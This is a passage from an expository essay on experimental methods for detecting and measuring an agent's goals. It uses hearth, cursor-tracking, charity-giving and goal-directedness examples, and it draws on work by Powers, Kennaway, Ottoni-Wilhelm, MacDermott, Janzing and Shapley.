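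Simon considered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another was that two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may be a good approximation for someone who values each additional dollar less than the last.

Economists would put the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable offers at the price that leaves the seller indifferent between selling and keeping the house. A seller who wants as much money as possible would also accept either $16,000 or $25,000 if his only alternative were to keep a house worth $15,000 to him. To find out whether the extra money matters to a seller, the experimenter can make both offers at once. One who wants as much as possible will always take the higher offer, while a strict satisficer might take whichever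 he read first.

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews evidence that people at work often follow rules of this kind. Used-car dealers tend to set a high price, hold it for a fixed time and then cut it. Two nearly identical cars in the same yard can have different prices because one has been there longer. A week without customers does not change the price if the time isn't up. But dealers hold their prices for a shorter time where the population is denser and there are more competitors, which suggests that they care about selling. Someone who watched one price for a week would miss this, because the evidence is in how the holding time varies with local conditions.

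The response an experimenter sees depends on the rule the agent follows. Artinger and colleagues report that, in one study of taxi drivers, a simple rule best fitted most drivers' shifts, either stopping after a fixed number of hours or stopping after earning a fixed amount. If fares rose for a day, drivers with an earnings target would go home early and drivers with fixed hours would work as long as usual, though both may be driving for money. People who keep failing to reach an aspiration level may also lower it, so a response can appear late or fade.

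The third cause is a *dead band*, an engineer's term for a range in which a controller does nothing. Suppose a thermostat turns on the heating below 19°C and the cooling above 23°C. If someone opens a window and the room cools from 22°C to 20°C, neither comes on. People tending a fire have something similar, since few would get up to add a log for half a degree. The remedy is to change the temperature enough to leave the band, or to start near its edge. From 19.5°C, a fall of one degree turns on the heating.

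The fourth cause is that the agent can't affect the outcome in the circumstances the experimenter changes. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy in an enemy navy who sends false signals to lead submarines into minefields. On some days the signal does not arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If we guaranteed that the submarine would hit the mines on those days only, the spy would go on signalling, because the signals still matter on the other days. To find out that the spy signals in order to sink submarines, we have to guarantee the sinkings on days when the signal gets through.

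### Bringing the agent near indifference

At the usual cost of 3, the person still lights a fire when its light is removed, and light belongs to no minimal set. Suppose the price of wood rises until a fire costs 4.5. An ordinary fire is then worth 4 + 1 − 4.5 = 0.5, and a fire without light is worth −0.5. Each cell in the table gives the invented value of a fire and whether the person lights it.

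| Cost of a fire | Ordinary fire | Without light | Without heat | Without smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2: yes | 1: yes | −2: no | 2: yes |
| 4 | 1: yes | 0: no | −3: no | 1: yes |
| 4.5 | 0.5: yes | −0.5: no | −3.5: no | 0.5: yes |
| 5 | 0: no | −1: no | −4: no | 0: no |

The guarantee test also detects the light when the cost is 4.5. With the lamps on, an unlit hearth is worth 1 and a fire is still worth 0.5, so the person leaves the hearth unlit. Smoke is worth nothing to the person, so it makes no difference at any cost.

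The general method is to bring the agent near indifference and then intervene. The *margin* of a chosen action is the amount by which it beats the best alternative. If the values of the outcomes are additive, removing an outcome changes the choice only if the outcome is worth at least as much as the margin. The margin at the hearth is 5 minus the cost, so removing the light stops the person at any cost from 4 up to just under 5. Detecting a weaker goal requires setting the cost more precisely. If light were worth only 0.1, the experimenter would have to find a cost between 4 and 4.1. In practice, the experimenter can raise the cost in small steps until the person stops lighting fires, and then go back one step.

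When a person is nearly indifferent, though, even a small side effect of the intervention can change the choice. Suppose the stove door that hides the flames also squeaks, and the person minds the squeak at 0.6. At a cost of 4.5, a squeaky fire is worth −0.1 even when its light is visible. The person would stop because of the squeak, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute this to the loss of the light. The experimenter could detect the mistake by testing a glass door with the same squeak. At a cost of 3, the squeak could not change the decision. The method therefore needs stricter controls than the ordinary removal test. It also needs more trials, because a nearly indifferent person's choices will vary with mood.

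The experimenter can also offer a choice between two fires that differ only in the outcome of interest. Both cost the same and heat the room equally, but an iron door blocks the light from one. A person who gives the light any weight should choose the open fire. The experimenter has to swap the fires' positions from time to time, in case the person prefers the one on the left.

This version also works for people who don't add up values. Artinger and colleagues describe a rule called take-the-best, in which a person compares two options on the most informative feature and considers the next feature only if the options tie. Someone who chose between fires this way, with heat first, would consider their light only if they were equally warm. No price would make that person nearly indifferent between a warm fire and a cooler, brighter one, but making the fires equally warm would.

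### Whether a hidden goal was a reason

One could fairly object that the light was no part of why the person lit the original, cheaper fire, since they would have lit it even if it gave no light. On this view, the case with expensive wood shows only what they would act for in different circumstances.

Someone buys a coat because it is warm. She also likes the colour, but she would have bought the coat in grey. It would be misleading to say she bought it for the colour, even though she counted the colour in its favour. Raising the price until she hesitates, and then offering only grey, would show that the colour counts for something, but would not make it her reason for buying the coat at the original price. Ward and colleagues' definition likewise excludes the light as a reason for the fire, because at a cost of 3 the decision did not depend on the light.

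The reply to the objection must therefore be modest. Testing near indifference shows what the agent gives weight to, including things that were not needed for the act. Kamm's Counterfactual Test would go further and count the light as intended. But the higher price may itself have made the person think of the light. To claim that the light mattered on an ordinary evening, we need evidence from one, such as whether the person moves the screen beside the hearth.

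A strict satisficer is different. If the householder really doesn't care about logs beyond the hundredth, the extra 20 or 50 never counted in the decision, and an experiment that offers 120 and 150 at the same price will find no preference between them. The hundred logs are then the goal, and the surplus is a side effect.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Some goals are hard to detect for the opposite reason. The agent responds to every disturbance so well that the outcome hardly changes. Suppose someone keeps a room at 20°C by tending the fire, and an experimenter opens a window that would cool the room by 6°C if nobody did anything. The person puts on three extra logs, and the room cools by only half a degree. An observer who recorded only the temperature would see almost no effect from the window and would miss the extra logs, which show what the person was doing to keep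 the room warm.

William Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, turned this into a test, which has four steps:

1. Guess which variable the agent is keeping at some value.
2. Disturb it, and work out how far it would move if nobody opposed the disturbance.
3. Compare this with how far it actually moves. If it moves much less, look for the behaviour that cancels the disturbance.
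4. Stop the agent from sensing the variable, and check that the control breaks down.

In his simplest experiment, a practised subject held a handle and watched a short bar of light, the cursor, on a screen. The computer added a slowly changing random number, the disturbance, to the position of the handle, so that

Cursor = Handle + Disturbance

The subject could see the cursor but not the disturbance, and had to keep the cursor level with a row of dots for a minute. The cursor typically strayed from that level by about 2% of the full scale. If the level of the dots is 0, Handle is nearly equal to −Disturbance, and the record of the handle was indeed a mirror image of the disturbance.

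Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, found the same pattern in a simulated controller over 1,000 seconds. The table gives correlations, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Variables | Powers's subjects (typical size) | Kennaway's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and handle (or output) | Above 0.99 | −0.999 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Below 0.1 | 0.043 |
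| Handle (or output) and controlled variable | Below 0.1 | 0.002 |

In Kennaway's simulation, a correlation below about 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. The disturbance can affect the subject's hand only through the cursor, yet the cursor correlates with neither the disturbance nor the hand. A researcher looking for what guides the hand would normally discard the cursor as irrelevant.

The small errors that remain explain this. Powers's data suggested that people correct an error by moving the handle at a speed that depends on the error's size. To keep up with the disturbance, the handle has to move fastest when the disturbance is changing fastest, so that is when the error is largest. The error therefore follows the disturbance's rate of change, not its level. A quantity that varies within limits passes through any given level about as often rising as falling, so its level and its rate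 of change are uncorrelated in the long run. Kennaway proves this under mild conditions.

Kennaway points out that if we push steadily on a passive object, such as a ball in a bowl, it comes to rest away from the bottom, at a distance proportional to the push. But the controller in his simulation brings the variable all the way back while the push continues.

### Four cursors and one handle

In Powers's most useful experiment for our purposes, the subject saw four cursors side by side, each with its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four by the same amount, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Powers asked the subject to pick any cursor and hold it steady. That cursor's position was the subject's goal, and the movements of the other three were side effects.

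To find the chosen cursor, Powers first calculated how much each cursor would vary if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated, in which case their variances would add. As an invented example, suppose the handle alone and the disturbance alone would each give a cursor a variance of 100. The expected variance is then 200, and an actual variance of 5 would mean that something was cancelling most of the movement.

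Powers expressed the comparison as a stability factor, which is 0 for a cursor that varies as much as expected and negative for one that varies less. For a controlled cursor it was typically between −4 and −9. For the others it ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and came close to 0 in runs of ten minutes. When he covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, control broke down, while covering any of the others had no effect.

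Correlations would have pointed to the wrong cursor. In short runs, the handle's correlation with the ignored cursors ranged from 0 to 0.8, while its correlation with the cursor the subject was holding steady was normally below 0.1. Powers reports typical values for practised subjects, not averages for a stated number of people, so the figures are little guide to how much people differ. But −4 and 0 are far apart, and the cardboard provides an independent check.

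In a further version, Powers asked subjects to keep some other feature of the display constant. For example, a subject could keep the first and fourth cursors level with each other while both moved up and down. An experimenter who tested each cursor separately would find no control of either, because the goal was to keep the difference between their positions at zero. When every outcome tested gives a null result, the agent's goal may just be an outcome that wasn't tested.

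Kennaway gives a household example of the same mistake. A candle beside a thermostat makes the furnace work less, so the rest of the room cools. This would puzzle someone who thought the controlled variable was the temperature of the whole room, because the thermostat controls only the temperature where it hangs.

### Rats, windows and wills

Powers also applied the idea to rats that press a lever a fixed number of times for each pellet. If a rat keeps its supply of food at a set rate, free pellets should reduce its pressing by exactly the number of presses that would have earned them. For a hypothetical rat that keeps its supply at 3 pellets a minute and has to press 10 times for each, one free pellet a minute should reduce its pressing from 30 to 20 presses a minute.

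| Free pellets per minute | Presses per minute | Total pellets per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

The last column never changes. Powers says published observations agree with the prediction that the rat stops pressing once the free food equals the amount it normally earns. The account also implies that a rat will press faster when each pellet takes more presses, although Powers notes that this pattern would not hold at extreme requirements, because the effort itself becomes a disturbance.

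The size of the compensation does not measure how much the agent cares. Powers changed the link between handle and cursor so that the same handle movement had a larger effect near the edges of the screen than at the centre. Subjects moved the handle differently and kept the cursor just as steady, and most did not notice the change. Their handle movements related differently to the disturbance because the link had changed, not because of any change in the subjects.

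Control also makes outcomes hard to remove. If a faulty chimney loses half the heat, the person may burn twice as much wood to keep the room as warm as before. Kennaway observes that an experimenter who tries to set a controlled variable either overpowers the controller, which may then behave abnormally, or only adds another disturbance. By Woodward's first condition, the faulty chimney is not an intervention on the room's warmth, because the person's own efforts still affect it. A hood that removes all the heat meets the condition, because burning more wood no longer warms the room.

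The disturbance must therefore be one the agent can counteract. If it is too strong or too fast, the outcome varies roughly as it would without control, and the test fails to detect the agent's goal. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the disturbance varied about ten times as fast as the controller could respond, and the correlation between disturbance and output disappeared.

Powers held that organisms control only what they sense, which limits his test. Someone who makes a will acts for an outcome that will occur after her death, so the tester has no perception of it to block. She can still respond to news about whether the will would bring about that outcome, and would sign a new one if a lawyer told her that the first was invalid. The test also finds controlled variables in thermostats, which Kenton and colleagues don't count as agents by themselves, so passing it is not enough to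 show a goal in their sense.

### When no response means no goal

An unchanged action is good evidence against a goal if the experimenter could have expected a change had the outcome mattered. Wide interventions therefore make better tests. Moving the cheese so that its chance of being on the right falls to 0.1 is a better test than stopping at 0.6, and a delivery of 50 logs is a better test than one of 120.

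The experiment also needs a *positive control*, a change that ought to affect the behaviour if the set-up works. Removing the heat is a positive control for the hearth. If the person still lights the fire, they may not have heard that the heat is gone, or they may be acting from habit, so their indifference to the missing light isn't evidence about whether they want the light. But heat is worth 4, so a test that detects its loss might still miss the loss of something worth 1.

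A better control is the same size as the effect the experimenter wants to rule out. To test whether the smoke is worth at least 1 to the person, we can first add a fee of 1 for each fire. When a fire costs 3, the fee reduces its value from 2 to 1 and the person still lights it, so removing the smoke at that price could not have revealed a benefit of 1. When a fire costs 4.5, the fee reduces its value from 0.5 to −0.5 and the person stops. If they keep lighting fires at that price when we remove the smoke instead of adding the fee, we can conclude that the smoke is worth less than 1 to them.

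A finer measure of behaviour, such as the weight of the wood, the delay before the fire is lit or how hard the mouse pushes at a barrier, can also reveal some responses that a yes-or-no measure misses, without making the action harder or easier. But such measures may also change for reasons unrelated to the goal, as when a wet log takes longer to catch.

The experimenter should state the smallest effect that would matter before running the experiment, because choosing it afterwards would let them pick whichever figure suited the result. Suppose people near indifference light a fire on 60 of 100 ordinary evenings and on 58 of 100 evenings without smoke. The rate falls by 2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 12. If a change of 10 points would matter, this experiment has not ruled it out. The same percentages over 400 evenings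 of each kind would narrow the interval to between a fall of about 9 points and a rise of about 5, which would rule it out.

Even then, the conclusion holds only for the range tested. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward calls a generalisation *invariant* if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees, so a generalisation can be useful within some limits and fail outside them. For example, if heat is worth 4 and light is worth 1, "Removing the light does not stop the person from lighting a fire" is true while a fire costs less than 4 and false from 4 to just under 5. An experimenter who reports this generalisation should therefore also give the price of wood.

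## Measuring how strongly an outcome drives behaviour

Someone who lights fires for both heat and light may care much more about one than the other. But the claim that light strongly drives this person's behaviour could mean three different things:

- Light is worth a lot to the person.
- The person lights far fewer fires when a fire gives no light.
- Assuming that the person wants light is a good way to predict when they will light a fire.

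A measure of any one of these can be a poor guide to the other two.

### Worth and effect

So far, the person has lit a fire whenever it was worth more than an unlit hearth. Real people are less consistent, especially when they are nearly indifferent. We can allow for this by letting the chance of a fire rise smoothly with its net worth, along a logistic curve:

Chance of a fire = 1 / (1 + e^(−net worth))

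Here e is about 2.72. The chance is one half when the net worth is 0, and it approaches 0 as the net worth becomes very negative and 1 as it becomes very positive. With heat still worth 4 and light worth 1, the chances are as follows.

| Cost of a fire | Ordinary fire | Without light | Without heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| 4.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.029 |
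| 8 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

Light is worth 1 in every row, but removing it lowers the chance of a fire by 0.150 when a fire costs 3 and by only 0.011 when it costs nothing. Comparing effects across situations can therefore be misleading. Removing the light when a fire costs 4.5 lowers the chance by 0.245, which is nearly the same as the 0.262 from removing the heat when a fire costs nothing, although heat is worth four times as much as light.

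If the logistic curve is right, we can recover the worth of the light from the odds, which are the chance of a fire divided by the chance of no fire. At a cost of 3, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 with light and 2.7 to 1 without it. At a cost of 0, they are about 148 to 1 and 55 to 1. In both cases, removing the light divides the odds by e, so their natural logarithm falls by 1. This is hard to measure when a fire is almost certain. Over 100 evenings at a cost of 0, we expect the person to go without a fire about once with light and about twice without it.

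Changes in the odds also depend on how erratic the person is. If the chance of a fire depended on only half the net worth, removing the light would lower the log odds by 0.5. An experimenter could therefore mistake an erratic person who values light at 1 for a steady person who values it at 0.5. One way to avoid this is to measure the worth of light in firewood. The experimenter keeps the light and increases the firewood each fire takes until the person lights as few fires as they did without light. For a person who values light at 1, the necessary increase is 1, whether they are steady or erratic.

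### Giving to a charity that is already funded

Economists have tried to measure the strength of two motives for giving to charity. Donors may want the charity to have more money, or they may want to give. The economist James Andreoni called the satisfaction of giving *warm glow*, and in 1989 proposed a model that includes both motives. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use this version of it:

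Utility = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

Here x is the money the donor keeps, g is the donor's gift, and G is the total the charity receives, including the gift. The weight α measures concern for the charity's total, and β measures warm glow. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

A donor with α = 0.6 and β = 0 is a pure altruist in this model. Suppose she has $46 and other people give the charity $4. She wants the charity to have 60% of the combined $50, which is $30, so she gives $26. Now suppose the government takes $6 from her in tax and passes it to the charity. She has $40 and the charity has $10. The total is still $50, so she still wants the charity to have $30, and she gives $20. Her gift falls by the full $6, which economists call complete *crowd-out*.

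The tax matters because extra money for the charity also makes an altruist better off. If a stranger had provided the $6, the combined amount would have been $56 and she would have wanted the charity to have $33.60, so her gift would have fallen by only $2.40. A donor who keeps giving after a partial guarantee may therefore care only about the charity's total.

Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, avoided this complication by fixing the total the charity received. Each student picked one of ten charities to receive $10 from the experimenter. The student then got $10 and could give any part of it to the charity. (In one of the six sessions, both amounts were $15.) For every dollar the student gave, the experimenter gave a dollar less, so the charity's total stayed the same and a pure altruist would keep everything.

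Of the 102 students who showed they understood the arrangement, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of the student's money. Crumpler and Grossman compare this with experiments in which gifts did increase the charity's total and people gave between 30% and 49%. They conclude that warm glow motivates a substantial proportion of giving, at least in the laboratory.

The remaining gifts could have other causes. Each one saved the experimenter money, and students may have thought the experimenter wanted them to give. In the last four sessions, the students first answered two quiz questions about where the money would go. Among those who understood the arrangement, 51% gave in these sessions, compared with 77% in the first two. The questions may have made it clearer that giving was futile, or led students to think the experimenter expected them to keep the money. *An Experimental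 Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving*, a 2011 discussion paper, addresses the concern about saving the experimenter money by adding a treatment in which the experimenters themselves are the recipients.

### Why one measurement of crowd-out is not enough

Many earlier experiments measured crowd-out at a single level of giving by others, and treated anything less than complete crowd-out as evidence of both motives. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues show that such a measurement says little about their relative strength. Suppose a donor has $40, others give $10, and crowd-out is 80%. All four of these donors fit:

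| Weight on the charity's total (α) | Weight on warm glow (β) | Warm glow's share of the two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 100% |

The last donor doesn't care what the charity receives. She gives 80% of whatever she has, so a $6 tax lowers her gift by $4.80 simply because she is poorer.

The remedy is to measure crowd-out at more than one level of giving by others. As others give more, another dollar for the charity matters less to a donor, but the warm glow from her own gift does not depend on what they give. If she has both motives, crowd-out should therefore fall as their giving rises.

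Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this with 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a different child whose home had extensive fire damage. A foundation gave a fixed sum to buy books for the child, and the student could add to it. Nobody else was providing books, so the total depended only on the foundation and the student. Each student made six decisions with different sums, and the experimenters carried out one, chosen at random.

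Two pairs of decisions measured crowd-out. Within each pair, the foundation gave $6 more and the student had $6 less.

| Foundation's gift | Student's money | Crowd-out | Crowd-out allowing for gifts of nothing or everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4, then $10 | $46, then $40 | 94% | 97% |
| $28, then $34 | $46, then $40 | 77% | 82% |

The last column corrects for students who gave nothing or everything and so could not have given less or more. The results are consistent with pure altruism at the low level but not at the high level (p = 0.034), so an experimenter who measured only one level would have reached a conclusion that depended on which level it was. The evidence that crowd-out was lower at the high level is weaker (p = 0.07).

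Using all six decisions, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated α at 0.594 and β at 0.021 for a representative donor, so warm glow had 3.4% of the combined weight. But they calculate that once others give more than about $62, a donor with $40 and these weights would respond at the margin almost entirely to warm glow. When one motive is close to satisfied, another with a small weight can account for nearly all of the remaining response.

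The estimates for individuals varied widely. Of the 78 students whose weights the researchers could estimate, 37 were motivated only by altruism, 33 by both altruism and warm glow, and 8 only by warm glow. The median share for warm glow was 2.6%, but the mean was 21%.

We can use the estimates for the representative donor to predict behaviour in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment. With the charity's total fixed, the term for G no longer affects the choice, and the best gift is β / (1 − α) of the donor's money. This is 0.021 / 0.406, or about 5%, a quarter of the share that the students in the experiment gave. The donors and causes differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but the gap is a reason not to treat either as a general measure of warm glow.

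The strength of warm glow may vary even for one person giving to one cause. Carpenter (2018), in *The Shape of Warm Glow*, estimated it from a real fundraiser that varied the incentive to give. Among donors who said warm glow was their main motive, larger gifts produced more of it, but each additional dollar added less.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single choice, the calculation works like this:

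1. Pick a utility function that the agent might be pursuing, such as 1 for getting cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every average utility the agent could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness. These policies choose options with higher expected utility more often, following the logistic curve when there are two options. They differ only in a number that sets how closely the choices follow utility.
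3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts what the agent does. The score for a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the agent's actual choices.
4. Subtract the score for choosing at random.

In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and scores −0.50. Giving each direction a 50% chance scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

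Using random policies in the second step lets the measure cover clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. It also makes the result independent of the units of utility. If we double every utility, a policy that follows utility half as closely makes the same predictions, so the score stays the same. The score therefore can't measure how much the cheese is worth to the mouse.

We can calculate the score for the person at the hearth using the logistic chances for a fire that costs 3. The first column of figures below covers only ordinary evenings. In the other columns, half the evenings are ordinary, and on the rest the person knows that a hood will remove the heat or that a stove door will hide the light. Smoke still goes up the chimney whenever the fire is lit.

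| What we suppose the person wants | Ordinary evenings only | Half with the hood | Half with the stove door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Light | 0.33 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Smoke | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Heat, light and low cost, weighted 4, 1 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

On ordinary evenings, all the hypotheses score the same, because someone who wanted only smoke would light just as many fires. The hood separates heat from smoke. Someone who wanted smoke would light as many fires with the hood as without it, but this person lights a fire on 88% of ordinary evenings and 12% of evenings with the hood. These rates average 50%, so the smoke and light hypotheses both predict no better than a coin toss, even though light is worth 1 to the person.

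In the stove door example, smoke scores higher than light because the person still lights a fire on 73% of the evenings when the closed door blocks its light. The smoke hypothesis can predict frequent fires on every evening, but the light hypothesis can only predict a 50% chance of a fire when the door is closed, since a person who wanted only light would then be indifferent. A high score is therefore not enough to show that an outcome is a goal. The experimenter also has to vary the links between the action and its outcomes, and compare the outcome with other possible goals, including combinations of outcomes.

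MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the situations in which the agent acts, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from outcomes that merely accompany them. The score is always 0 for an outcome that the agent can't affect. It doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance would correct this.

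The score also doesn't separate ends from means. Suppose a fire helps a baby sleep only by warming the room. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome, here the warmth, as for the final one. The earlier tests can separate the two by breaking the link between warmth and sleep.

How easy a goal is to reach also affects the score. In a simulation, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the score for programs that moved around a grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four, the score for reaching the target fell, although every program still moved optimally. More ways of moving led to the target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that a program was aiming for it.

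A later paper, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), finds conceptual and technical problems with this definition and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of interacting agents. The hearth example supports part of this criticism, because the scores depend on which evenings and hypotheses the investigator selects. But two investigators who make the same selections will get the same scores, so the objection applies more strongly to a single figure for how goal-directed a person is than to a comparison of heat and smoke over a stated set of evenings.

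### Cutting an arrow

We can also measure the strength of the arrow from a link to the agent's behaviour without supposing that the agent has any utility function. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, treat an arrow in a causal diagram as a wire that carries information. To measure its strength, they cut the wire and feed the open end with random values that occur as often as the real ones did. The strength is the difference this makes to the joint distribution P of all the variables:

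Strength = sum over all cases of P(case) × log₂ [P(case) / P(case after cutting)]

Vaccination illustrates what cutting an arrow means. Older people may ask for a vaccine more often and also benefit from it less. Cutting the arrow from the wish to be vaccinated to infection corresponds to giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of people's ages or wishes.

In the hearth example, suppose that each evening one coin toss decides whether the hood is on and another decides whether the stove door is closed. The experimenter normally tells the person the truth about both. To cut the arrow from heat to lighting the fire, the experimenter instead uses a third coin toss to decide what to say about the hood, and the person believes it. If the person had always lit a fire when it would give heat and never otherwise, the strength of this arrow would be 1 bit, the information in one coin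 toss.

With the logistic chances and a cost of 3, the arrow's strength is about 0.44 bits for heat and 0.019 bits for light. It is 0 for smoke, because news about smoke doesn't change what the person does. Heat is worth four times as much as light, but its arrow is about 23 times as strong.

The strength also depends on how often the link changes. If the hood were on only one evening in twenty, the strength for heat would fall to about 0.09 bits, even though the person would respond to the hood in the same way. If the hood were never on, the strength would be 0. Janzing and colleagues chose this feature because they wanted to measure the influence a cause actually has, not the influence it could have under rare conditions. An experimenter comparing two people's goals should therefore use the same mix of evenings for both.

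The strengths of individual arrows don't have to add up to the strength of the whole set. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a sender who sends several copies of one random bit to a receiver, who goes by the majority. With three copies, cutting any one arrow makes no difference, so each arrow has a strength of 0, but the three together have a strength of 1 bit.

The strengths of two arrows can also add up to more than the strength of the pair. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Someone sets the first switch by tossing a coin, and the second always copies it, so the lamp is always off. Cutting either switch's arrow to the lamp, or both arrows, would make the lamp come on half the time. Each arrow therefore has a strength of 1 bit, and so does the pair.

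*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that Janzing and colleagues did not intend these strengths to represent contributions to a result. Adding them up and assigning each cause a percentage of the result would therefore misuse the measure.

### Dividing the credit between goals

When the benefits of heat and light add together, we can credit heat with 4 of the 5 units and light with 1. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that no such division exists when causes interact. If two people lay bricks, we can count how many each of them laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would not tell us how much of the wall each person built.

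Lewontin was criticising attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment by splitting up their variance. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing and colleagues likewise warn that a share of the variance cannot in general be attributed to one cause if the effects are nonlinear or the causes are correlated.

The philosopher Elliott Sober developed the argument in 1988. We can say how much each of two forces contributes to a movement because each force has its own component, regardless of the other force. But if a plant grows only when it has both a certain gene and fertiliser, no amount of growth belongs to the gene alone. We can still ask what difference the gene makes, but the answer depends on whether the plant has fertiliser.

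In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley gave a rule for dividing credit, which he applied to sharing the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. We add the members one at a time and record how much each adds to the total. Each member's share is the average of those amounts over all possible orders. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole, that members who always contribute the same get equal shares, and that members who never add anything get nothing.

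If heat and light are substitutes, so that either alone is worth the full 4, the first one added contributes 4 and the second contributes 0. If they are complements, worth 4 only together, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 4. In both cases, averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of (4 + 0) / 2 = 2.

The table also includes a person who values heat and light at 2 each, so the two together are worth 4. A fire costs 3, and the chances follow the logistic curve.

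| | Substitutes | Worths add up | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of either one alone | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Worth of both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value of each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of an ordinary fire | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chance if the fire gives no light | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Chance if there is light in any case | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The three people have identical Shapley values and light ordinary fires equally often, but they respond very differently when we remove the light with a stove door or guarantee it with a lamp. We could not predict these responses from the Shapley values alone.

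Shapley proved that his conditions determine a single division. Those conditions are reasonable if two housemates, one who wants heat and one who wants light, have to split the bill for firewood. But they do not imply that half of the decision to light the fire came from the wish for heat, so the proof doesn't refute Lewontin and Sober.

To recover most of the information missing from the Shapley values, we can subtract the worth of heat alone and the worth of light alone from the worth of both. This *interaction* is −4 for substitutes, 0 when the worths add up, and 4 for complements. Together with the two Shapley values, it lets us work out every worth in the table. Three goals would need four interactions, one for each pair and one for all three together, and more goals would need still more. With many goals, it may be more practical to report what the agent did under each removal and guarantee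 than to divide the credit.
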